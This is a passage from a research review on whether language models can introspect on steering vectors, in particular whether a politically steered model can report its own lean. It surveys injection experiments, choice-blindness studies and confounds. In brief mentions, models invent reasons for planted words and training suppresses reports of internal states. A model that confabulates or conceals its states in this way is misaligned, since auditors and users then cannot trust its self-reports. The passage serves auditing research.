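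Lindsey then injected the "bread" vector over the earlier sentence, before the planted word, without changing the conversation's text. The model now accepted "bread" as intended more often, sometimes inventing a reason for having thought of it. Lindsey also tested a different word's vector to check whether any injection would have the same effect. Injecting "bread" after the planted word did not have a similar effect. If the model only reread the conversation, the earlier injection should have made no difference, so the model seems to compare the planted word with something it computed before that word appeared.

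The model is mistaken when it accepts the word as its own, since it didn't choose the word. But the mistake shows that the model's judgement about what it meant depends on an earlier internal state. The invented reasons show that part of such a reply can depend on an internal state while other parts are made up. If a steered model said it was conservative because it had always valued tradition, the label "conservative" might depend on its internal state even if the explanation was invented.

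In a political version, the researcher could ask whether the government should raise taxes on the rich, plant the answer "No", and ask whether the model meant it. In some trials, the researcher would add a conservative vector over the original question. The model should then accept the answer more often than it does with no vector, with a liberal vector, or with a conservative vector added only after the answer. "No" is a better answer to plant than "Conservative", because the vector might make the model favour a political word anyway. The main difficulty is that a model trained to be neutral may treat every one-sided answer as out of character, and so disown "No" whatever its activations were.

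In Opus 4.1, this effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network and absent at the later layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the model uses several narrow mechanisms instead of one general ability. A model could therefore correctly disown planted political answers and still be unable to report which way a steering vector had pushed it.

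### Reporting after the vector is off

In the injected-thought experiment, the vector is still active while the model replies, so it can affect the words of the report directly. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoided this problem in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They wrote the first exchange in advance and ran it through the model with a vector active in the middle layers. They then switched the vector off and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. By then, the only trace of the vector was in the key-value cache. They supplied the opening of the answer, "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

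With a plain explanation of the experiment, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without it and 0.3% with it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt explaining how a model can draw on its earlier computations, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 points, to 0.8%.

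These figures make a "yes" far more informative than a "no". If half the trials contained an injection, a "yes" would be right about 98% of the time and a "no" about 62% of the time. If a model were equally accurate on political vectors, an auditor could put some weight on a reported change, but the absence of a report would be little evidence that the model was unchanged.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model carried information about which of nine concepts they had injected. They gave it a numbered list and asked for a number, shuffling the list between trials so that a tendency to say "love" would not produce the right digit. They measured the result as mutual information, which is how much knowing the injected concept reduces the uncertainty about the model's choice:

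I = H(choice) − H(choice | injected concept)

H is uncertainty in bits. Random guessing scores zero, and perfect identification of nine equally common concepts scores log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The informative document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, which is roughly the difference between narrowing nine concepts to six and narrowing them to four or five. The scores varied widely between concepts. The model almost always chose "programming" when that was the injected concept, but it also chose "programming" 43% of the time across all the concepts. It almost never chose "bread".

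Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to read these choices from a layer near the end of the network. The detection signal and the information about the concept were both strong there and dropped sharply in the last few layers. Hu and colleagues saw a similar drop in Mistral, where the effect of their rightward push on a tax question faded in the last two layers. The drop helps the case for introspection, because a steered model that calls itself neutral may still carry usable information about the steering. For the same reason, vgel and colleagues suggest that the 20% success rate for Claude may be a lower bound.

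The effect of the prompt is harder to explain. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed salient, the model was most accurate, at 84%, when a page of meaningless filler text replaced the informative document. The model also did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained it, so it apparently couldn't tell what they had done. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because false alarms rose to 97%. A political experiment would therefore need several wordings of the question, each with its own sham trials.

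To adapt this design, a researcher could add a conservative vector over a fixed, neutral conversation about how parliaments work, then switch it off before the model chooses from a shuffled, numbered list of political positions. A correct number couldn't come from the text or from a bias toward the word "conservative". The list should have more options than "left" and "right", since a choice between two carries at most one bit. It might also separate economic from social positions, because steering doesn't always move both together.

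Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also call the ability "concept-specific intervention reporting", and they think later layers may simply read an injected pattern that has persisted in the cache. Such a report would be grounded and internal, but it would not show that the model represents the pattern as a state of its own, which Lindsey's metacognitive condition requires.

### How an injection could lead to a report

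Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that detect an injected vector, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. By default, the model answers "No", and a group of features in the later layers, which they call gates, promotes that answer. An injected vector activates many other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection. These features respond to different kinds of disturbance. If together they suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "Yes".

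Macar and colleagues checked this by injecting concepts while resetting up to 200 gates to their normal values. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the concept when they wrote the "Yes" for it fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, so noticing an injection and naming it seem to rely on largely different parts of the network.

A model might notice that someone has pushed its politics without knowing which way. The gate that Macar and colleagues studied most closely became less active under strong pushes in either direction along a vector. They also tested pairs of easily detected concepts, steering with the vector from one concept to the other and then with its reverse. The model detected both directions in 23.3% of pairs. A conservative-minus-liberal vector has the same form, and its reverse pushes the model to the left. Detecting both pushes would show that the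 model is sensitive to a disturbance, but it wouldn't amount to a description of its lean. Some critics go further and argue that detection carries no information about content.

The ability appears to come from alignment training. Before this training, Gemma said "yes" on about 40% of trials whether or not there was an injection. Macar and colleagues then compared versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at successive stages of training. It first told the two kinds of trial apart after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

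Training also seems to hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. If a steered model denies having political views, someone who favours the introspective reading can therefore argue that it may have access to its state but have learned not to report it. But removing refusals could also make a model more willing to make up political views, so the researcher would have to show that the model reports a lean under steering and not in sham trials.

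In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave models a task that left them less freedom to make up an answer. The model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a vector at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label of the affected word or with "none". The text is the same in every version of a trial, and only the first token of the answer counts, so the model has no earlier output of its own to use as evidence.

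Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in several of the political steering studies, found the right word on 44% of trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Qwen3 4B found it on 54% and Gemma 3 12B on 66%. Llama also gave false alarms, answering "none" on only 63% of the trials without an injection. Random vectors of the same size gave less than 7% accuracy in every model. When Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten words with the concept's name and injected nothing, accuracy was at most about 11%. The size of the disturbance and the meaning of the concept word therefore don't explain the result on their own.

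Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" influence whether the model reports any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which position it reports. To separate these roles, they gave the gate heads the outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads the outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word on 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word on 3 to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to normal suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the position.

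The word "gate" refers to different components in the two accounts. Macar and colleagues found no single critical attention head, while Zou and colleagues studied attention heads because their task requires the model to carry a location from one token to another. In both accounts, a model can hold information about an injection and still not report it.

The political equivalent would give the model ten short, neutral paragraphs, with a conservative vector active over one of them, and ask it to identify that paragraph in a single token. The model could succeed just by noticing a disturbance, so a stricter version would put a liberal vector over another paragraph and ask only for the conservative one.

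However, researchers shouldn't expect the same accuracy with political steering. Zou and colleagues selected the 300 concepts that each model located best. They also injected very large vectors. In Llama, the vector was six times the normal size of the activations at that token, whereas Tam used 15 to 30% for political steering. A model may find it much harder to locate a vector small enough to let it keep writing sensible paragraphs about taxes.

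### From a passing concept to a political lean

"Ocean" is something the model represents at a particular moment, whereas a political lean is a tendency to answer many questions in a certain way, including questions nobody has asked yet. *Navigating the digital spectrum* had to infer its models' positions from their answers to a series of propositions. A model can represent conservatism without leaning conservative, as a person can think about it without being conservative. So while "I was thinking about the ocean" is accurate if the ocean vector was active, "I lean conservative" is accurate only if the model would also give conservative answers on taxes, immigration and other issues.

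The same difference applies to vectors. Lindsey's method, applied to the prompt "Tell me about conservatism", would produce a topic vector. A model might detect this vector and name its topic correctly while its answers on taxes stayed the same. A vector made by contrasting conservative and liberal answers might change the model's answers on taxes without activating a representation of the word "conservatism". An experiment on political self-description needs a vector that changes the answers, and a topic vector would make a useful comparison. Lindsey leaves open whether the method would work for propensities and preferences, and whether models link an injected state to the assistant or to someone else in the conversation.

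There is some evidence that models can report their dispositions. Lindsey describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices and found that the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues later found that this could happen even when training changed only a single steering vector. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default character of chat models, draws on a similar result to suggest that one direction can support both a learned trait and the model's recognition of it. Lindsey thinks the mechanism may resemble the one behind reports of injected thoughts.

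If this is right, a single direction might make a model both argue against tax rises and call itself conservative. This is the best available reason to expect the introspective reading to extend to politics. The evidence is still indirect, because a vector trained on risky choices may also make words about risk more likely. A political study using such a vector would need the same precautions as the word experiments, including answers given as shuffled numbers.

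Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested a vector much closer to a disposition, with discouraging results. The vector was the difference in activations between Qwen and a version of it that had developed emergent misalignment, a broad pattern of harmful behaviour that can follow from narrow training, such as training on insecure code. It raised "yes" answers to the question about an injection by only 2.0 points on average, compared with 16.6 points on questions with no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The researchers do not count this as detection, although under one poetic prompt the vector had a large effect on the question about injection and almost none on the control questions.

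This test was preliminary, and the vector had not been confirmed to capture misalignment specifically, but it did much worse than vectors for single words in the same model. Ferrara's almost entirely negative results with injected pain suggest that reports can also fail for states that aren't dispositions.

Models may be able to put only some of their internal representations into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question. A commentary on that paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), describes a reportable set of representations in a band of intermediate layers. A political direction outside such a set could affect a model's answers throughout a conversation without the model being able to report it.

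A model might also describe its lean accurately by working out how it would answer a few policy questions and describing the pattern, without reading off an internal state that represents "conservative". Lindsey calls this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to internal states. Self-modelling may be the more natural way to describe a disposition accurately. A researcher could look for it by asking the steered model to predict its answers to new policy questions, then asking it those questions in separate conversations with the same vector active. If the model has only detected the idea of conservatism, it might call itself conservative but fail to predict which of its answers the vector has changed.

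## The view that the model infers its lean from its own answers

On this view, the model infers its political lean only by classifying its own answers, as it would classify anyone else's. It has already written those answers, so it doesn't need to predict them. In the opening trial, it could base its self-description on its own paragraph against higher taxes. Lindsey's internality condition excludes self-descriptions inferred this way.

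### How people learn their own attitudes

The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which he set out in full in 1972, gives a similar account of people. It holds that people learn their own attitudes partly by observing their behavior and its circumstances, then concluding what an onlooker would. They rely on this most when their internal cues are weak or ambiguous. The theory fits the steered model well, since even Lindsey's best model detected an injected word on only about a fifth of trials, whereas a paragraph against taxes is easy to classify.

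Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which Bem and a colleague had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen to write the essay moved towards its position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A model that infers its political lean from its answers might similarly call itself conservative without detecting any change.

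Nisbett and Wilson themselves compared people's self-reports with outsiders' guesses. In one experiment, women read the file of a job applicant and rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then estimated how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file also estimated these influences, using one-line descriptions of the facts.

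For the intelligence rating, the women's estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.94, and the observers' estimates at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the women's correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

The evidence is weaker than those correlations suggest. Each compares only five averages, and with so few points, a correlation as strong as 0.8, positive or negative, occurs by chance about one time in ten. Averaging also hides anything that individual women knew about their own reasons. And the women were explaining what had caused their judgements, which is harder than saying what the judgements were. A steered model that says it leans conservative isn't explaining why it does. Comparing the model with an observer is still a good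 test, even if the result for people doesn't apply to the model.

### Voters who defended altered answers

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, researchers at Lund University in Sweden, secretly reversed two of people's answers on a survey of moral opinions (*Lifting the Veil of Morality*, 2012). They found that 69% of participants missed at least one of the changes, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

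Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, applied the method to voters in the Swedish general election of 2010. They asked people in Malmö and Lund to mark their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line between the left and right coalitions, then to rate 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased". Meanwhile, the experimenter filled in a second sheet that favoured the other side and secretly stuck it over the first. The experimenter did this to 113 people and left the answers of a control group of 47 unchanged.

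The experimenters altered an average of 6.8 answers per person and asked people to explain about four of them. People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, saying they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. They often gave well-informed arguments for the altered answers they didn't correct. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92% of people accepted a total that placed them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions then moved towards that total by an average of 15.9 millimetres, compared with 1.7 in the control group.

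Hall and colleagues report that 48% were willing to consider changing coalition, but this includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. About 29% left the side they had started on, with 10% switching to the other side and 19% becoming undecided.

The effect also appeared in the United States before the 2016 presidential election. In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, then moved their ratings towards the middle. In the paper version, people corrected 12% of the altered ratings they discussed, and 94% justified their apparent open-mindedness. In an online version with 498 people, they corrected 41%. The researchers suggest that people treated the ratings as evidence of their own views, because they believed they had written them and would otherwise have had to have made several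 large mistakes. Online, a software error is a more believable explanation for the ratings.

Self-reading doesn't explain everything in these experiments. Altering people's ratings didn't change their overall judgement of the candidates in either American experiment. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions when they ran a version in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change, so some trace of the original attitude must have survived. In a closely related test with planted words, Lindsey also found that an earlier internal state influenced which words a model would accept as its own.

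In the Swedish choice-blindness study, the experimenters changed voters' written answers but not their attitudes, so voters who relied on the answers described their attitudes wrongly. A steering vector may change both a model's internal state and its answers, in which case a model that relied on its answers would still describe itself correctly. An accurate self-description therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on its internal state or its answers. To find out, a researcher has to make the two conflict, for example by steering the model to the right and replacing its answer on taxes with a left-leaning one before asking about its politics.

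### What privileged access requires

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection in a way that would exclude self-reading. They were responding to Comșa and Shanahan, who count a report as introspection if it is accurate and causally linked to the internal state. In Song and colleagues' counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. If the person reads it and says they have a fever, their report is accurate and has the right causal link, but they haven't introspected. In the political experiment, the paragraph on taxes corresponds to the thermometer.

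Under their definition, a model introspects when it learns about its internal state by a process more reliable than any that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with enough computing power could examine every activation and match almost anything the model reported. For political steering, the natural third party is a second copy of the model that reads the same transcript without the steering vector, which takes about the same amount of computation. If the copy identifies the steered model's lean just as well, the test gives no evidence of privileged access.

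Song and colleagues applied the idea to sampling temperature, the example that Comșa and Shanahan had used. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to classify their own temperature as high or low. The answer was nearly always "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the true setting. In a second experiment, models estimated their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models.

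The first result is good evidence of self-reading. The second is weaker, because no model did better than chance, and a tie between two models that are guessing is little evidence of where either gets its information. Temperature is also a poor test of privileged access. It takes effect only after the last layer, when the software picks a token from the model's probabilities, so it affects the activations only through the tokens selected. A political vector changes the activations directly, which at least gives the model something internal to detect.

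A researcher could create a simple political counterpart to the crazy sentence by asking an unsteered model to write a speech for a Republican senator and then asking about the model's own politics. If the model now describes itself as conservative, it is treating text it wrote on request as evidence of its own views.

### Cues in the input

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that existing tests often allow a model to succeed by using cues in its input. They state the requirement in terms of mutual information, the measure that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used for injected concepts. If t is the text the model has read, h its activations and y the correct report, a test of privileged access needs

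I(t; y) to be low and I(h; y) to be high.

Suppose a researcher steers a model left on half the trials and right on the other half, so the direction carries one bit of information. Before the model writes anything, the text is identical across trials and I(t; y) is zero. The model then writes its paragraph on taxes, and a reader can identify the steering direction from the text 95% of the time, with errors equally common on both sides. The text now carries at least 0.71 bits, so the activations can add at most 0.29. A correct self-description at this point is very little evidence of introspection.

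Singh and colleagues re-examined two studies modelled on biofeedback, in which people learn to control their heart rate or brain activity by watching a readout. In the first, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model was given sentences with labels that reflected its own activations along some direction, then had to label new ones. One direction came from a probe trained to recognize wrongdoing in sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The model could therefore do the task by judging whether each sentence described wrongdoing, without monitoring its activations.

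Singh and colleagues shuffled the right-and-wrong labels before training the probe to remove that shortcut. The resulting direction was still a real property of the activations, but it no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The accuracy of two Llama models fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label. When the direction came from the main pattern of variation in the activations, a simple classifier using only the input embeddings (the numbers that represent the tokens before any layer has processed them) generally matched or beat the models.

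In the other biofeedback study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict how strongly their activations favoured a fact they had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and the false answer "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

A political study could easily repeat these mistakes. If a researcher labels sentences by the model's score on Tam's partisan direction, the model can predict the labels by recognizing which sentences sound Republican. Shuffling the labels would expose this. But failure on the shuffled version wouldn't prove that the model has no access to its states, because the model already has words for left and right, while an arbitrary direction may be very hard to learn from examples.

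Singh and colleagues also extended Lindsey's test for injected thoughts by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to keep bringing it up. When the only options were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B often called these trials injections. When the researchers added a third option for a manipulated prompt, none of the models could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. The models may therefore have been detecting that something was odd, whether it came from an injection or from the prompt.

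That is a fair objection to claims that a model can detect interference with its activations. It is a less complete answer to Lindsey, because outsiders couldn't run the same test on Lindsey's Claude models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the injections that worked best were at layer 2 of 80, where the activations are still close to the input. Lindsey's worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network. A vector added at layer 2 may act much like a changed prompt, so it is less surprising that a model would confuse the two.

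The confusion also matters less for a question about political lean. If a model has moved to the right, "I lean conservative" is accurate whether a vector or an instruction moved it. The model does need to distinguish the two when asked whether someone has tampered with it.

Singh and colleagues go further and argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model also uses its activations to label a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They want evidence from inside the network that one process monitors another, which behavioural tests cannot supply. Someone auditing a model for political slant could do without that evidence, because a self-report more accurate than an outsider's reading of the transcript would be useful whatever process produced it.

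### When self-reading is enough

Singh and colleagues set aside a weaker idea of self-knowledge, which they consider easy to satisfy. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, for example, holds that people learn their own attitudes through the same kind of inference they use on others. This ease is an advantage for someone using a chatbot. After ten questions about taxes and schools, a user can ask which way the answers have leaned and get a useful summary without a probe or a second model. Saying "My answers so far have leaned right" would be more honest than claiming to have no political views.

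On this view, the model's self-description summarizes the lean expressed in its answers, so it can only be as reliable as those answers. If the model hasn't yet written anything political, it has no answers from which to infer a lean, so the view predicts the same self-description whether the researcher steers the model left, right or not at all. A consistent difference between those trials would count against the view.

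A model also can't infer its lean from its answers when they conceal it, which is when an auditor most needs help. Ministral adopted the user's side in Pradhan and colleagues' study, so its replies would indicate the user's politics instead of its own. Muse Glimmer's policy replies didn't express its views, so it couldn't infer a lean from them.

A steering vector may distort how the model reads its own answers. In Zhang's study, Llama-2 seemed to judge policy statements relative to its own shifted position, so after being steered to the right it might read its own conservative paragraph and call itself a moderate. An unsteered copy given the same transcript would then describe those answers more accurately than the steered model would.

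### Self-reading within a single reply

Asking about the model's politics at the start of a fresh conversation, with the vector active, only partly prevents self-reading. It removes the earlier answers, but each token the model writes still becomes input for the next. Suppose its reply begins, "That depends on how much of their own money you think families should keep", and goes on to say that it leans conservative. By the time the model writes "conservative", its input includes a slanted sentence that it could draw on, even if the vector only changed the phrasing of the opening.

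The problem is worse for models that write out their reasoning before they reply. Such a model might state positions on taxes and abortion in text the user never sees, then describe its politics in one word. A researcher who read only the final reply would wrongly conclude that the self-description came first.

The cleanest solution is to turn off written reasoning and score only the first token of the reply, with letters or numbers standing for the political positions. The model then has no words of its own from which to infer its lean. If the model normally opens with a phrase such as "As an AI", the researcher can supply the start of the answer, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did with "The answer is".

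For longer replies, the researcher can instead cut the reply just before the word "conservative" and give the fragment to the same model with no vector active. The words in the fragment were enough to produce the label if this model also continues with "conservative", but not if it is equally likely to write "liberal". Cutting the reply at earlier points shows where the text begins to indicate the label.

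The model without the vector has to process the fragment from scratch, because reusing the steered model's key-value cache would pass on more than the words. Even an answer given in the first token rules out only self-reading, since the vector can still directly affect the choice of that token.

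## The view that the vector puts the words in the answer

A vector made from conservative text may simply make the word "conservative" more likely in any sentence, including one about the model. The model could then describe its lean correctly in its first token, without rereading its answers or drawing on the lean itself. This is a political example of what Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing.

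### Two paths from the vector to the report

To test whether a report depends on a state, a researcher changes the state and checks whether the report changes with it. In political steering, the researcher hopes that the vector gives the model a conservative lean and that this lean leads the model to call itself conservative. But the researcher controls only the vector, which may give the model a conservative lean and separately make it write "conservative". The lean and the report then have a common cause, but neither affects the other.

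The usual results are the same whether the self-report depends on the lean or the vector puts the words in the answer directly. In both cases the report is accurate, and reversing the vector reverses both the lean and the report. The report can thus seem to meet Lindsey's grounding condition when it doesn't. To separate the two cases, the researcher would have to remove the lean and leave every other effect of the vector in place, which no current method can guarantee. Morris and Plunkett therefore recommend looking for interventions that could plausibly produce an accurate report only through the state itself.

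Training can cause the same problem. Training a model to take risks might separately teach it to call itself a risk-taker, and Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary training on self-reports does lead to bypassing. Bypassing matters to an auditor because a bypassed report may stop being accurate when conditions change. If a later instruction made the steered model's policy answers neutral again but the vector still made the word "conservative" more likely, the model would go on calling itself conservative.

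### Why politics is a hard case

The direct path can be very simple. At the end of the network, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, by multiplying the residual stream by a list of numbers that belongs to that token. Let C be the list for "conservative" and L the list for "liberal". Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so an injected vector αv stays in the running total unless later layers cancel it. If we ignore the rescaling that models apply before the last step, the injection changes the gap between the two words' scores by

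α v·(C − L)

This expression doesn't include the user's question, so if the result is positive, the vector favours "conservative" over "liberal" whether the sentence is about the model, a newspaper or a conservative estimate of building costs.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this kind of calculation for attitudes to risk. They trained Gemma 3 12B to pick the safe option in various scenarios, without telling it which option was safe, and the model then identified itself as safe when asked. Most of what it learned amounted to adding one constant vector. The ten tokens that this vector favoured most included "cautious", "cautions", words for lowering or reducing in several languages, and "clarinet". The vector that makes the model describe itself as careful therefore also favours words about caution. This direct effect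 was small for a vector of length one, so its importance depends on how strongly the vector is added.

Vectors for broader values may have a similar effect. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied ten values, such as tradition and power, and found that some of the neurons behind a model's expression of a value raise the scores of many words related to that value.

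But a political vector doesn't necessarily favour its own side's label. When Tam prompted the model with "Bernie Sanders represents", the leftward push produced "the progressive wing of the Democratic Party" and the rightward push produced "the radical left". Conservatives often talk about the left, so a vector made from their writing may favour words such as "left" and "socialist". The direct path could then make a right-steered model call itself left-wing. If the model correctly called itself right-wing instead, that answer would be harder to dismiss as an effect of vocabulary.

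Steering can also change the wording of an answer without changing its position. Tam's two completions about Obamacare both opposed repeal. The one steered left made the argument through an invented quotation from Harry Reid, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, and the one steered right listed medical charities that opposed repeal. A steered model's description of itself could also change only in wording.

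As a precaution, the researcher can remove the part of the vector that directly separates the two labels by injecting v − (v·d)d instead of v, where d is C − L scaled to length one. If the self-description still shifts, the vector's direct effect on the labels is not the only cause. Later layers could still turn what is left of the vector into the same preference for one label.

### Noticing an injection and naming it

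Morris and Plunkett thought the problem did not affect the detection step of Lindsey's experiment, but they considered the model's naming of the concept much weaker evidence. Pearson-Vogel's blog post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025) illustrates why. When a model with an active "bread" vector was asked what it was thinking about, it described the soft texture and nutty aroma of a loaf, and the vector alone could account for the whole description.

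Applied to politics, this reasoning would make "something has changed my political views" better evidence of introspection than "I lean conservative", although an auditor wants the second answer.

A reader of Morris and Plunkett's post questioned the exemption with a story about a playwright. Someone bets the playwright $1,000 that they can't work the word "aardvark" naturally into a play about a surgeon who stimulates patients' brains. In one scene the surgeon asks a patient whether they feel anything, and the playwright has the patient say "yes" and then report seeing an aardvark. The patient has to say "yes" first for the scene to make sense, so the answer isn't evidence of what anyone felt. Language models can also plan a few words ahead, so a "bread" vector might make a model claim to detect an injection in order to mention bread.

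In response to the objection, Lindsey tried a variant of the prompt that let the model mention bread without saying "yes", and detection hardly fell. The reader accepted this as decent evidence, but Morris and Plunkett added a note that even detection might not avoid causal bypassing. Another suggestion in the discussion was to ask about a concept other than the injected one, since a model that is only being pushed to talk about bread should then be less likely to say "yes".

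Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, then repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama 3.1 405B on 31.7%. Neither named the right concept on more than 14% of trials at any layer, even though the grader accepted loose matches such as "cold" for "snow". Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

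Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partial access to the content of an injection, we'd expect many wrong guesses to be close in meaning to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but can't identify it, and that when they name the right concept, the active vector supplies the word.

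Their other experiments support the view that detection and naming are separate. When they replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word, naming improved more than detection. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply and correct ones after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer, as if the vector took time to overcome the default. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes this gap between detection and naming as a general pattern in the field.

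In another experiment they switched the vector off before Qwen began to reply. Qwen still detected the injection about as often, but it mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection had been at layer 50 or later. For injections at layers 20 to 40, mentions did not fall significantly. An active vector therefore explains much of the correct naming at later layers, but it can't be the only source of the right word at every layer.

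Lederman and Mahowald also checked whether a steered model would make other unlikely claims. With the vector at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen answered on 29% of trials that it could feel hands, and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model, whose transcript it had read, as often as in itself. At some layers, it reported its own injections more often than it made any of these other claims, and the evidence for detection comes from those layers.

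They had earlier taken the gap between self and other as a sign of direct access. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself also lowered the rate of "yes" answers in the early layers, which meant that prompt length could explain the gap. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detection was more robust across prompts and produced no false positives, so the dependence on wording may vary between models.

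In political steering, a model may detect a disturbance but report a default label. If the default is "progressive", the model will seem to identify every leftward push and miss every rightward one. Its accuracy averaged over both directions would be 50%, no better than guessing. Whether detecting a change should count as introspection on its own is a separate dispute. Zou and colleagues, in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, argue that it can, as long as the answer depends on the change, doesn't rely on the model's written output and isn't merely the change turned into words.

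### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection might also make a model more willing to say "yes" to anything. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) argue in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that this undermines yes-or-no tests in small models. They rely on a measurement of Llama 3.1 8B from *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). In that study, the researchers injected a concept into one sentence and asked the model whether it detected a thought there, then repeated the injection with factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts towards "yes" on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999.

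The two shifts were nearly equal in size, with an average difference of 0.01 logits. This is stronger evidence than the high correlation, which could still occur if one shift were always twice the other. The model's "yes" to the detection question therefore contained nothing specific to detection.

Lindsey's similar check on Claude counted "yes" answers, which can miss a real shift. The difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" gives the log-odds of "yes", and if z is that difference, the chance of "yes" over "no" is

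p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Llama's value of z on the detection question was −3.96 without an injection, and the strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19. The same injection raised z by 3.22 on the factual questions. Suppose z started at −10 on one of those questions because the model was very sure of the answer.

| Question | z before | z after | Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after |
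|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | −3.96 | −0.77 | 1.9% | 31.6% |
| Can humans breathe underwater? | −10.00 | −6.78 | 0.005% | 0.11% |

In 100 trials, the model would say "yes" to the detection question about 32 times and probably never to the factual one. Someone counting answers would conclude that the injection affected only the question about the model's internal state, although it moved both questions by almost the same amount.

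A political test could go wrong in the same way. "Do you have political views?" might start at −4 and "Do you have a passport?" at −10. An equal push toward "yes" on both could change only the first answer, and the model would then seem to have discovered its politics.

This result applies to one small model, where only injections in the earliest layers caused strong shifts towards "yes". From layer 8 onwards, the average shift was slightly towards "no" on both kinds of question. Tam steered the same model at layer 18, so a general "yes" bias may not be the main worry there, although the political vectors and doses differ from those in this test. In the large models, Lederman and Mahowald found that injection mostly shifted the internal scores for factual questions towards "no", so the answer counts had not missed a shift towards "yes".

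Llama 3.1 8B also had more information about the injection than its yes-or-no answers showed. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, it identified which of ten sentences contained the injection with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. A general preference for "yes" can't help with that task. This ability, too, worked only for injections in the early layers.

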